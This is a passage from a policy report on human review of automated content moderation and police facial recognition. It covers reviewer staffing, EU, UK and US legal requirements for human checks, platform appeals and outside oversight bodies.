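where p is the expected precision and m is the margin of error. For a precision of 91% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 3,100. Suppose that a platform wants a separate estimate for each of 20 types of violation in each of 50 languages. It needs about 3.1 million labels. At 200 labels a day and 60 working days a quarter, that is work for about 260 people, or nearly 800 if three people label every item. Facebook and Instagram had 15,000 moderators in 2020.

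Finding what the AI missed takes much larger samples, because most posts break no rule. If 0.075% of viewed items contain nudity, a random sample of 3,100 would include two or three. A platform can therefore justify using AI in measurement to pick out likely violations for people to label, as long as people also label a random sample of the rest.

Reviewers' labels don't capture everything they contribute. A moderator who follows local politics may notice that an ordinary word has become a slur and tell the people who write the rules. If a platform dismisses its reviewers in one language, it may keep years of their decisions but lose everyone who could explain why the latest decisions look wrong.

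### How many reviewers to keep

A platform also needs people for the day when it has to switch the AI off. If software handles a share s of the review requests, switching it off multiplies the work of the remaining reviewers by

1 ÷ (1 − s)

If human reviewers had to take over the AI's share of the work, their workload would double at Meta's reported level of 50% automation and grow tenfold in a category that is 90% automated. A company is unlikely to keep ten times the staff it needs on an ordinary day, so it has to decide beforehand which cases can wait. Threats to life and child abuse should come first.

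Keeping an older model ready is cheaper than keeping thousands of moderators, and engineers may be able to restore it within minutes. But it may have the same fault as the model it replaces, or be unable to apply rules written since it was last used. In the pandemic, YouTube lost most of its reviewers overnight and fell back on software. A software failure could be harder to handle, because a platform cannot quickly rehire and train moderators whose contracts it has let lapse.

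Failures also create appeals. If one in ten people affected by the three-day bug in the earlier example had appealed, Meta would have received about 170,000 extra appeals. About 120 reviewers, each handling 200 a day, would need a week to clear them. Reviewers are most needed when nobody yet knows what has gone wrong. If engineers can identify the affected posts, they can restore them all at once, and nobody has to appeal.

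A platform can run a drill to find out whether it has kept enough human reviewers. For one day, people review all the cases in one category and language, while the AI records its decisions but doesn't act on them. The backlog at the end of that day shows how short-staffed the platform would be if the AI failed, and the reviewers' decisions provide fresh labels for testing the AI.

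## What the law requires a human to decide

Platforms run such drills by choice, but the law requires some human checks. The rules differ in when the person has to act. A judge may have to approve a search before it starts, an employee may have to confirm a flag before the police hear of it, or a company may only have to offer a review to people who complain. The rules also differ in how much the person has to do, and one test of each is whether an operator could comply by employing a reviewer who approves everything.

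### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. Refusing a loan can count. Closing an account that its owner needs for work probably does too, but removing a single post usually doesn't.

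A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene, so a human may get involved only after the harm is done. Police forces follow a separate EU directive with a similar rule, and neither set of rules covers national security.

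An operator cannot avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve", according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017. The human role counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

Courts have also looked at what the human reviewer actually did. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims by drivers whom Uber had locked out of its app over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the human role little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as solely automated.

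Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the bank could not explain the score. A company that supplies flags to a platform could face the same argument if the platform's reviewers nearly always follow them. The ruling sets no threshold for how often they would have to do so.

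The court had been more specific in a 2022 case about airline passengers. EU countries automatically check passenger records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the matches found that at least five out of six were wrong. The court said that a person must review each match before police act on it, and that reviewers need clear and objective criteria. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, partly because a reviewer could not tell why such a system had picked a passenger.

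### Live facial recognition in the EU

The EU AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only to systems that identify people remotely, in real time, in publicly accessible spaces, and for law enforcement. A supermarket's watchlist is therefore outside the ban, although the GDPR still applies to it. Police can't avoid the ban by adding a short delay, because the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

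The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 33*, on a European Commission website, describes the exceptions. Police may search for missing people and certain victims of crime, respond to certain terrorist threats and threats to life, and look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use needs permission from a judge or an independent authority, normally in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*. In an emergency, police may start first but must request permission within 24 hours. Police can use the exceptions only in countries whose national law allows them.

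The judge approves a deployment before it has produced any alerts, so the judge does not decide whether a particular match is right. Under the Act, police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. If an officer accepted every alert, there would be a question whether those decisions were based "solely" on the output, as there was with Uber's reviewers.

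The Act is less strict about searches of stored footage. From December 2027, police will need permission from a judge or an administrative authority, but they can request it up to 48 hours after starting. They won't need permission for a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to a crime, so an ordinary search using a CCTV still of an unknown thief is exempt.

Some searches may fall outside these rules. The Act defines biometric data by a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which arguably don't include clothing. Police who follow someone from camera to camera by their red coat might therefore not need a judge's permission under the Act. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

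### Two people for one match

Article 14 of the AI Act sets a stricter check on individual matches. Its text, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Those authorities can detain people, so the exemption may remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

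The rule is not yet in force. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and delayed key obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the group of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the uses with a later deadline.

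A second reviewer can help a great deal if the two work independently. Suppose each catches 70% of false matches, roughly how often specialist examiners were right in the Australian passport test. The share that gets past both is

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

If the second reviewer copies the first, 30% of false matches get through. Howard's volunteers were swayed as much by a label from a person as by one from a computer, so the second reviewer should not see the first one's answer. Requiring both reviewers to agree also loses more true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, 19% are lost.

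The Act's preamble makes the two-person check easy to satisfy formally. Under Recital 73, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the two people can belong to the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. The recital adds that it could be enough for the system's log to record both verifications automatically. A log can show that two people clicked "confirm" at different times, but not whether either of them compared the faces.

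Most of Article 14 is about how developers design the product. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires that people be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and that they be aware they may rely on it too much. A developer could provide a clear explanation and a working override button, and the reviewer might still never use either.

### How permission to scan messages lapsed and returned

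EU law governs who may scan messages and who must check the results. The dispute over scanning goes back to December 2020, when the EU's confidentiality rules for electronic communications began to cover messaging apps and webmail. Companies that had been scanning messages voluntarily needed an exemption, and received a temporary one in 2021.

On 11 May 2022, the European Commission proposed permanent rules that would let authorities order companies to scan users' content. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, summarises the proposal as a duty to search everyone's content. This included encrypted messages, which companies would have had to scan on the user's device. The European Parliament and the national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, eventually rejected that part but could not agree on the rest. The temporary exemption was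 due to expire on 3 April 2026.

The Commission asked to extend the exemption by two years. On 11 March, the Parliament voted 458 to 103 for an extension with conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission’s proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*. The governments wanted the Commission's text unchanged, and talks broke down on 16 March, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports. Ten days later, a final vote in the Parliament confirmed that the exemption would expire. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, had grave concerns.

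Large companies continued scanning after the exemption lapsed on 3 April, which Meister describes as illegal because the confidentiality rules then applied to them in full. For almost four months, a company could report its users to the police based on a search it may have had no right to make.

In June, governments moved to revive the exemption. Euronews' *EU countries move to revive temporary message-scanning regime, but it could backfire* (2026) warned that this might derail the talks on a permanent law. The Council adopted its text on 2 July, and the Parliament amended it a week later to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The governments accepted the change. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, dated 24 July, permits voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028.

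### What the temporary law asks of reviewers

The final text of the *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) requires a person to confirm grooming, or material that nobody has previously identified as CSAM, before a company reports it. For a file that matches a known image, the regulation requires only general human oversight and, "where necessary", human intervention, so the company can report it without anybody opening the file. The 2021 rules made the same distinction.

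The lighter duty for known images is risky when the matching is loose, as it was when Amazon made a million false reports. Unless somebody opens the file, the company won't discover that an innocent picture matched by mistake.

The law doesn't specify what "human confirmation" involves. A reviewer who confirms every grooming flag would meet the literal requirement, although the company might still break other conditions. The company must limit errors as far as possible, correct their consequences without delay, and give users a way to complain. It must also tell users whose accounts it blocks how to complain to a regulator or go to court.

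Companies must publish a yearly report that includes the number and rate of false positives for the different technologies they use. The first reports are due in early 2027, six months after the law took effect. They could stop companies from combining an accurate hash matcher and a poor classifier in one figure. But if a company counts errors as Google did, by the flags that its reviewers reject, it will report no false positives when reviewers approve every flag.

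### The talks on permanent rules

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) sets out the positions in a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. The table compares them with the original proposal.

| | Commission's 2022 proposal | Parliament | National governments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must companies scan? | Yes, if they receive an order | Yes, if they receive an order aimed at suspects | No, but they may |
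| New abuse images | Included | Excluded | Most want them included; some want known images only |
| Grooming | Included | Excluded | At least nine countries want it included; France and Hungary call it a red line |
| Only named suspects? | No | Searches must target specific users | No |
| Judge's approval | An order from a judge or an independent authority | A judge approves each search in advance | Not for voluntary scanning |

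Neither side is completely united. At the end of September, the Parliament had still not settled whether an order could cover groups of users or parts of a service as well as individuals, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026) summarises a Council note in which the governments' negotiators said they had no mandate to accept targeted orders for private messages. Some governments oppose orders against specific users, while others oppose orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

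The main objection to the Parliament's plan is that scanning often gives police their first reason to suspect somebody, so a search limited to existing suspects would miss people nobody has noticed. Governments also point out that police can already demand a suspect's data from a company and examine it themselves. Limiting searches to known images would keep the most accurate method but miss new images and grooming conversations, which are more likely to involve a child in danger now.

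The Parliament has the stronger legal argument. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Green group, says in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) that any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court. The governments' own legal service largely agreed about private messages, objecting that the proposal still involved a general search, but it saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public posts.

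Negotiators have discussed "search plans" as a compromise. A company would apparently describe its technology and its safeguards against errors, and aim the search at part of a service or, where possible, at individual users. In September, even Germany's negotiators did not know exactly what the term meant. Such a plan would somewhat limit the search, but it would not require a judge to find grounds for suspecting anyone.

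Encryption is also in dispute again. The temporary law excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be applied" cover messages that a phone is about to encrypt, which is when client-side scanning would read them. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) notes that governments accepted this wording without committing to it in the permanent law. On 1 December, a leak revealed that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed dropping the explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association warns that this could permit client-side scanning (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026).

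National ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their negotiating position, and the next session with the Parliament is set for 8 December. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government children's safety was at risk unless negotiators agreed "without delay". If the 8 December session fails, scanning will remain lawful for now because the temporary law has 16 months left to run.

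### Britain's looser rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Companies may now automate most significant decisions about people, provided they tell those affected and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including face templates used to identify someone.

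Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". A reviewer who approves everything would probably not count as meaningful involvement. For an ordinary account closure, however, the consequence of a decision being solely automated is now mild, because the company can admit that it was automated and offer a review afterwards. Police have similar duties. They can withhold some of the safeguards to protect an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable.

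British police began using live facial recognition without a statute written for it, relying on common-law powers and on general data protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.

In the same case, South Wales Police pointed out that an officer checked each alert before anybody acted. The court held that this did not fulfil the force's legal duty to find out whether the software was biased, and observed that people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The Home Office's assurance that trained users check every match in the national database would be a weak defence against the same complaint.

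In 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Met's current policy. One of the two claimants was Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had stopped after a false alert. The case was mainly about whether the policy limits officers' discretion clearly enough, so the Met's victory does not show that its officers check alerts well. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025. Unless Parliament passes one, the human check on a live alert depends largely on police guidance and each force's own policy.

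### Files that no employee opened

In the United States, the most developed law on flagged messages concerns police opening the file. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search, but it restricts only the government. If a private company has already searched something, police may repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they go no further. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police go further when they open a file that the company only matched by its hash.

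In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to images that its employees had classed as CSAM. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened Luke Wilson's copies, but an investigator in San Diego did, without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled the search unlawful because Google had reported only a general category for each image, and the investigator learned what the pictures showed by looking at them. A California state court had already ruled the search of the same files lawful and upheld Wilson's separate state conviction.

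In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed with the Ninth that police needed a warrant. It still allowed the evidence because the officers had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had ruled for the police in 2018 and 2020. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that a hash match made it virtually certain what the file contained, so opening it revealed nothing important. The defendant in that case had not contested the matching's reliability.

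The Sixth Circuit's reasoning is persuasive for an exact copy of an image that a careful reviewer has seen. It would be much weaker for a classifier's guess or a loose match like Amazon's. The approach in *Wilson* doesn't require judging each technology, but it takes police and courts more time. Another appeals court treated NCMEC as part of the government in 2016, so its analysts may also be unable to look at a file that no company employee has opened, even when it could show a child in danger.

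These rulings give companies a reason to have employees open files, but not to have them judge the files carefully. Once an employee has viewed a picture, police can generally view it without a warrant, whether the employee studied it or clicked "report" after half a second. This would hold even if the reviewer opened and approved every file.

### Arrests that rest on a face match

US rules on police AI vary by place. Stateline reports that there is no consistent national framework, though more than a dozen states have laws on facial recognition, drones or number-plate readers. Several of them limit what police can do with a face match:

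- Washington, under a 2020 law, does not let a match be the only basis for probable cause, the level of evidence that police need for an arrest. Colorado has a similar rule.
- Maryland, under a 2024 law, requires additional evidence that police obtained independently.
- Virginia does not let officers use a match to establish probable cause in an application for a search or arrest warrant.

All of these rules require police to have some evidence beyond a reviewer's approval of a match. But a rule against relying "solely" on a match can be easy to meet. On a loose reading, the line-up in Robert Dillon's case would count as a second piece of evidence, even though it was built around the match. Maryland's requirement of independent evidence is better, and Detroit and Indiana address the problem directly by banning reliance on a match and a line-up alone.

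Virginia's rule could make such a line-up look like stronger evidence than it is. If the application leaves out the match, the judge may not learn that the suspect was found by software, and may treat the witness's identification as independent evidence. A safer rule would let the officer mention the match, require an explanation of how it led to the line-up, and give neither the match nor the line-up any weight without further evidence.

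California and Utah also regulate AI-drafted police reports. California requires the officer to sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. An officer can sign without reading closely, but the signature at least makes one named person responsible for the text.

### Could a reviewer approve everything?

The table applies this question to the main rules as they stand on 5 December 2026.

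| Rule | When a person must act | Main exemptions | In force? | Could a reviewer who approves everything satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | During the decision, or afterwards on request | Police, who have a similar rule; national security | Yes | No, if a court examines what the reviewer did |
| EU passenger checks | Before police act on a match | None for automatic matches | Yes | No, reviewers must apply objective criteria |
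| AI Act, live facial recognition | Before each use | National security; urgent uses can start first | Yes | A judge who approved every use could |
| AI Act, two-person check | Before anyone acts on a match | Police and border authorities, where a law finds it disproportionate | From 2 December 2027 | On paper, if there are two of them |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 | Before a report of new material or grooming | Matches with known files | Until 3 April 2028 | On paper |
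| UK automated decisions | During the decision, or afterwards on request | Some safeguards, in police investigations | Yes | Probably not, but many companies can automate openly instead |
| US warrants, under *Wilson* and *Maher* | Before police open a file | Files that an employee has opened | In the areas those courts cover | Yes, by opening every file |
| US state limits on face matches | Before an arrest | States without such a law | In some states | No, police need other evidence |

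Rules that require other evidence or real influence over the result are harder to satisfy with a rubber stamp than rules that require only a confirmation. They still depend on someone finding out what the reviewer did. Uber drivers had to go to court to show that the company's human review was symbolic, and a person stopped by police after a false alert may never see the log. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum share of false alerts that reviewers must catch or requires operators to test reviewers with planted cases.

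## Appeals and outside inspection

When a reviewer misses a mistake, the person it harms is often the first to notice. To get it corrected, that person needs to know what happened, get a reason they can dispute, and reach someone who can reverse the decision. Platform users in the EU have a legal right to most of this. People flagged by police often never find out, so correcting mistakes in their cases depends more on outside inspectors.

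### Appealing against a platform

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users three steps:

1. The platform sends a statement of reasons. It must give the rule and the facts behind the decision, and disclose whether software found the post or made the decision.
2. The user can complain to the platform, free of charge, for at least six months.
3. The user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the result.

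The user can also go to court. If the platform leaves up a reported post, the person who reported it can use the second and third steps, so the system can correct some false negatives as well as false positives.

In the second step, the law requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to make those decisions solely by automated means (Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The article does not expressly require a person to read each complaint. A platform might argue that it is enough for a manager to oversee an AI system and sample its answers, but that would be hard to defend to a user whose case nobody had looked at.

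The third step covers removals, account suspensions, lost advertising income and decisions to leave flagged content up, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform followed its own rules. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) shows how often it could make that judgment.

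| Result | Decisions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Found for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of these cases, but most of their wins don't show whether the platform was right. When the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

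The default wins went mainly to people who had lost an account. The centre accepted more than 5,000 such disputes and received the relevant content in fewer than 150. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content. When they sent it, the centre sided with them about two-thirds of the time. This may be because account bans are more accurate than content removals, or because platforms find it easier to produce the evidence when their case is strong.

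A successful appeal may also have no effect. Three civil-society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions on posts they had reported as hateful, but the centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. It does not receive consistent data on the rest.

The centre also excludes disputes about hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material. A user wrongly accused of sharing abuse images therefore cannot appeal there, although few accusations do more damage. The exclusion has a practical reason, since a dispute body would need legal permission to view the images. A regulator could provide a separate appeal route, with a small team authorised to view them.

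### What a reversal rate can show

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Both figures cover only appealed decisions, and people are more likely to appeal when they think they can win.

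A high reversal rate can come from careless moderation or from a careful appeals team. In a hypothetical example, two platforms each remove a million posts. On both, users appeal half of the wrongful removals and 1% of the correct ones. Neither platform restores a post that broke the rules.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 19,800 | 59,000 |
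| Share of justified appeals that succeed | 90% | 20% |
| Posts restored | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Reversal rate | 45% | 17% |
| Wrongful removals that remain | 11,000 | 90,000 |

Platform A has the higher reversal rate, although it makes a fifth as many mistakes and corrects far more of the ones that users appeal. An outsider who saw only the reversal rates would probably pick the wrong platform as the better one. To compare the platforms properly, an inspector needs an independent team to judge a random sample of removals that nobody appealed and another of appeals that the platform rejected.

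Dispute bodies have a further selection problem, because organisations send them batches of cases chosen to expose a weakness. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, Muslims and others, and Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platforms in 84% of those it reviewed. The result is good evidence of a gap, because most of the posts had either escaped the platforms' filters or never been assessed, but it doesn't mean that platforms misjudge 84% of all Slovak posts.

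Users choose which dispute body to approach and platforms pay most of the fees, so a body that often sides with users may attract more business. Regulators could check whether this affects decisions by sending the same cases to several bodies and comparing the results.

Reviewers judge an appeal by the platform's current rules. The European Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms, not the law. If a platform changes its rules to permit more abuse, people who report that abuse will lose appeals they would once have won.

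Successful appeals are most useful when someone looks for a common cause. In the 2022 case of the cartoon in Meta's bank of banned images, 98% of 215 appeals succeeded, but each success restored a single post and left the cause in place. A platform could find such causes if it grouped appeals by the hash, model version or sentence of policy behind the removal. A group with a 98% success rate would stand out even if the platform's average looked normal.

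### The Oversight Board's first case on a permanent ban

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was its first decision on whether Meta had been right to permanently disable an account. The case concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Two of his posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The Board agreed with Meta that these were serious threats and upheld the ban.

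Meta had not promptly reviewed either threat, so the journalist complained to employees she knew, who passed the case to internal specialists. After her first complaint, the specialists removed a different post about her. Only after the second did they identify the threats and close the account. The Board noted that somebody without such contacts would have had no recourse.

It also criticised how Meta treats the people it bans. Meta's pages contradicted each other on whether a user could lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes or ten. On Instagram, the only penalty before a permanent ban was a block on live broadcasts, which many people never make. The user in this case received that penalty ten times. A temporary ban on posting would have been more likely to change his behaviour, and it would do less harm than a permanent ban if the accusation were wrong.

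More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content they had never posted. Others said they could not appeal, or that their appeals were rejected within moments. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments cannot show how common wrongful bans are. But if the platform's records confirm that an appeal was rejected within moments, no person could have read it.

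The Board made no formal recommendations, because it treated the case as a pilot. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* lists five principles instead:

- Platforms should publish clear rules on permanent bans.
- They should give detailed reasons, including the role of automation and of any government request.
- They should share information about accounts that make credible threats of violence.
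- Users should be able to explain their appeal in writing, and human review should have priority in edge cases.
- Platforms should publish detailed figures on the accounts they disable.

The full decision adds that an appeal is not effective if the platform reruns the same automated process on the same information. This is a good test for any appeal, because a second review corrects little unless it brings in a new fact, such as a login history or a doctor's request, or a different reviewer.

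Meta chose this case and referred it to the Board, and the ban was easy to defend. The Board's charter does not let it hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts, so it could not choose one of the commenters' cases instead. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases. Those cases will reveal more if the Board can pick bans at random.

### Why people rarely learn that police flagged them

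A banned user at least knows that the account is gone. London's cameras wrongly flagged 10 people in the year to September 2025, and officers did not stop four of them, so those four presumably never found out. Someone whose photograph comes up in a database search is even less likely to know, because nothing happens to them unless an investigator pursues the lead.

People who are arrested may not learn that police used facial recognition to identify them. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that US officers often left facial recognition out of their reports, sometimes writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". Some secrecy is legitimate during an investigation, but the reasons for it mostly disappear once police have charged or cleared the person.

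What a defendant can then obtain varies. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defence, under a 1963 Supreme Court ruling, *Brady v. Maryland*. Courts have disagreed about how this applies to face searches:

- In Jacksonville, Florida, undercover officers photographed a man who sold them crack cocaine, and an analyst used a face database to identify him as Willie Lynch. Lynch asked to see the other faces the software had returned. In 2018 a Florida appeals court refused, partly because he could not show that they resembled him. He could hardly do so without seeing them.
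- In New Jersey, Francisco Arteaga became a suspect in a robbery after a face search by New York police. In 2023 a state appeals court ordered prosecutors to provide details of the search, including how the software worked, its error rates and the database.

The New Jersey approach is better, because the other candidates are possible suspects and their scores may show how weak the match was. But it helps only defendants who know that a search took place. Most American criminal cases also end in a guilty plea, sometimes before the defence has received all the evidence.

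In Britain, prosecutors must disclose material that could reasonably weaken their case or help the defence. People can also ask police for data held about them, but forces can withhold it to protect an investigation. Neither rule helps someone who doesn't suspect a search took place. A simple remedy would be for police to notify everyone they questioned because of a match, once the investigation is over, and tell them whether the match was wrong.

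Secret intelligence programmes are harder still to challenge. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant, which can include their messages with Americans. In 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to it because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Someone with access to the classified records therefore has to check the programme on their behalf.

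### An American watchdog with one member

Outside inspection was part of the job of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with five seats. Its members can read classified material, and it helped expose violations of Section 702. According to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025), the White House asked the board's Democratic members to resign on 21 January 2025, then fired Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, who had refused. That left only one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and the board needs three to conduct oversight business.

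A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the firings were unlawful. He wrote that unlimited power to remove members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). Two months later, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order while it considered the government's appeal.

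The fired members' position has since weakened. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The privacy board's case was still before the appeals court in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to preserve the board's independence.

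The board has continued to publish, and in April 2026 its staff issued a report on Section 702 under rules the full board adopted in 2024 for periods without a quorum. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the report as largely favourable. The board's staff found that recent reforms had improved compliance, and warned that FBI staff might be searching for Americans' information too rarely. Such searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

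In 2023, when the board had all five members, the majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' information, and Williams was one of two who disagreed. By 2026 no colleague was left to write the opposing view, and a reader who saw only the board's name on the report would not know that. The staff may still be right about the programme's value, and missed threats do real harm.

The PCLOB's loss of members also matters in Europe, because the agreement that lets companies send Europeans' data to the United States relies partly on the board's independent reports. In an interview with Just Security, LeBlanc described European concern about whether that data is still adequately protected.

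### Inspectors without staff, powers or speed

The US Department of Homeland Security's own Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated complaints against the department's agencies, including those that enforce immigration law. In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly all of the office's roughly 150 staff, saying that such offices obstructed immigration enforcement. After civil-rights groups sued, the department told a court that it would keep the office open, as the law requires, and it brought in a much smaller staff. The same year, immigration agents began using a phone app to identify people by their faces. With so few investigators, the office can still accept complaints about the app but will struggle to investigate many of them.

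Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner reviews how police keep DNA and fingerprints, and promotes a code of practice for public cameras. Police and councils in England and Wales must take the code into account, but the commissioner cannot fine them or order them to switch a camera off. The previous government planned to abolish the post, but its bill failed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The commissioner had already resigned, and after an interim successor left that August, the post stood empty for months. The data law of 2025 left the post in place. In its December 2025 consultation on facial recognition, the Home Office proposed a new oversight body for such tools. The commissioner's experience suggests checking whether any such body could enter a control room and demand the logs, and whether it could stop a deployment.

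The EU has stronger powers over platforms. The Commission supervises the largest ones and can fine them up to 6% of their global revenue, as RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) explains. It has moved slowly. It opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

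In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta's appeals did not let users explain their case or supply evidence. The Oversight Board's fourth principle addresses the same defect. Because the finding was preliminary, Meta could respond to it and did not have to change anything. By the spring of 2026, Appeals Centre Europe was still reporting that platforms sent it no content in most disputes over accounts. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are working on shared standards for providing it. A deadline with a penalty for each missing file would give platforms a stronger reason to comply.

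### A city rule that missed a private network

An inspector with ample powers can still examine the wrong system. The 2022 New Orleans ordinance limited police facial recognition to certain violent crimes, but from 2023 officers could get live alerts from Project NOLA's private cameras by downloading an app, as Lartey reports.

The automatic alerts bypassed the official channels for requesting searches, so an auditor could have examined every search police requested through those channels and found nothing wrong. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests before *The Washington Post* revealed them in May 2025. By then, the police superintendent had paused the alerts to check whether they complied with the law.

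The cameras helped police after the New Year's attack that killed 14 people in 2025, and in the hunt for ten prisoners who escaped from the city jail that May. Elected officials might have approved live alerts for cases like these, but no one asked them. In approving the alerts, they could also have set a threshold, limited the watchlist and required a count of false alerts.

A better rule would apply to any face match that police receive, whoever produced it. To test for private sources, an inspector can take a random sample of arrest reports, find out how the officer first learned where each suspect was, and look for the corresponding search in the official log. This check would have exposed the New Orleans arrangement without a leak, because it would have turned up arrests with no matching entry.

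### Searches that the logs gave away

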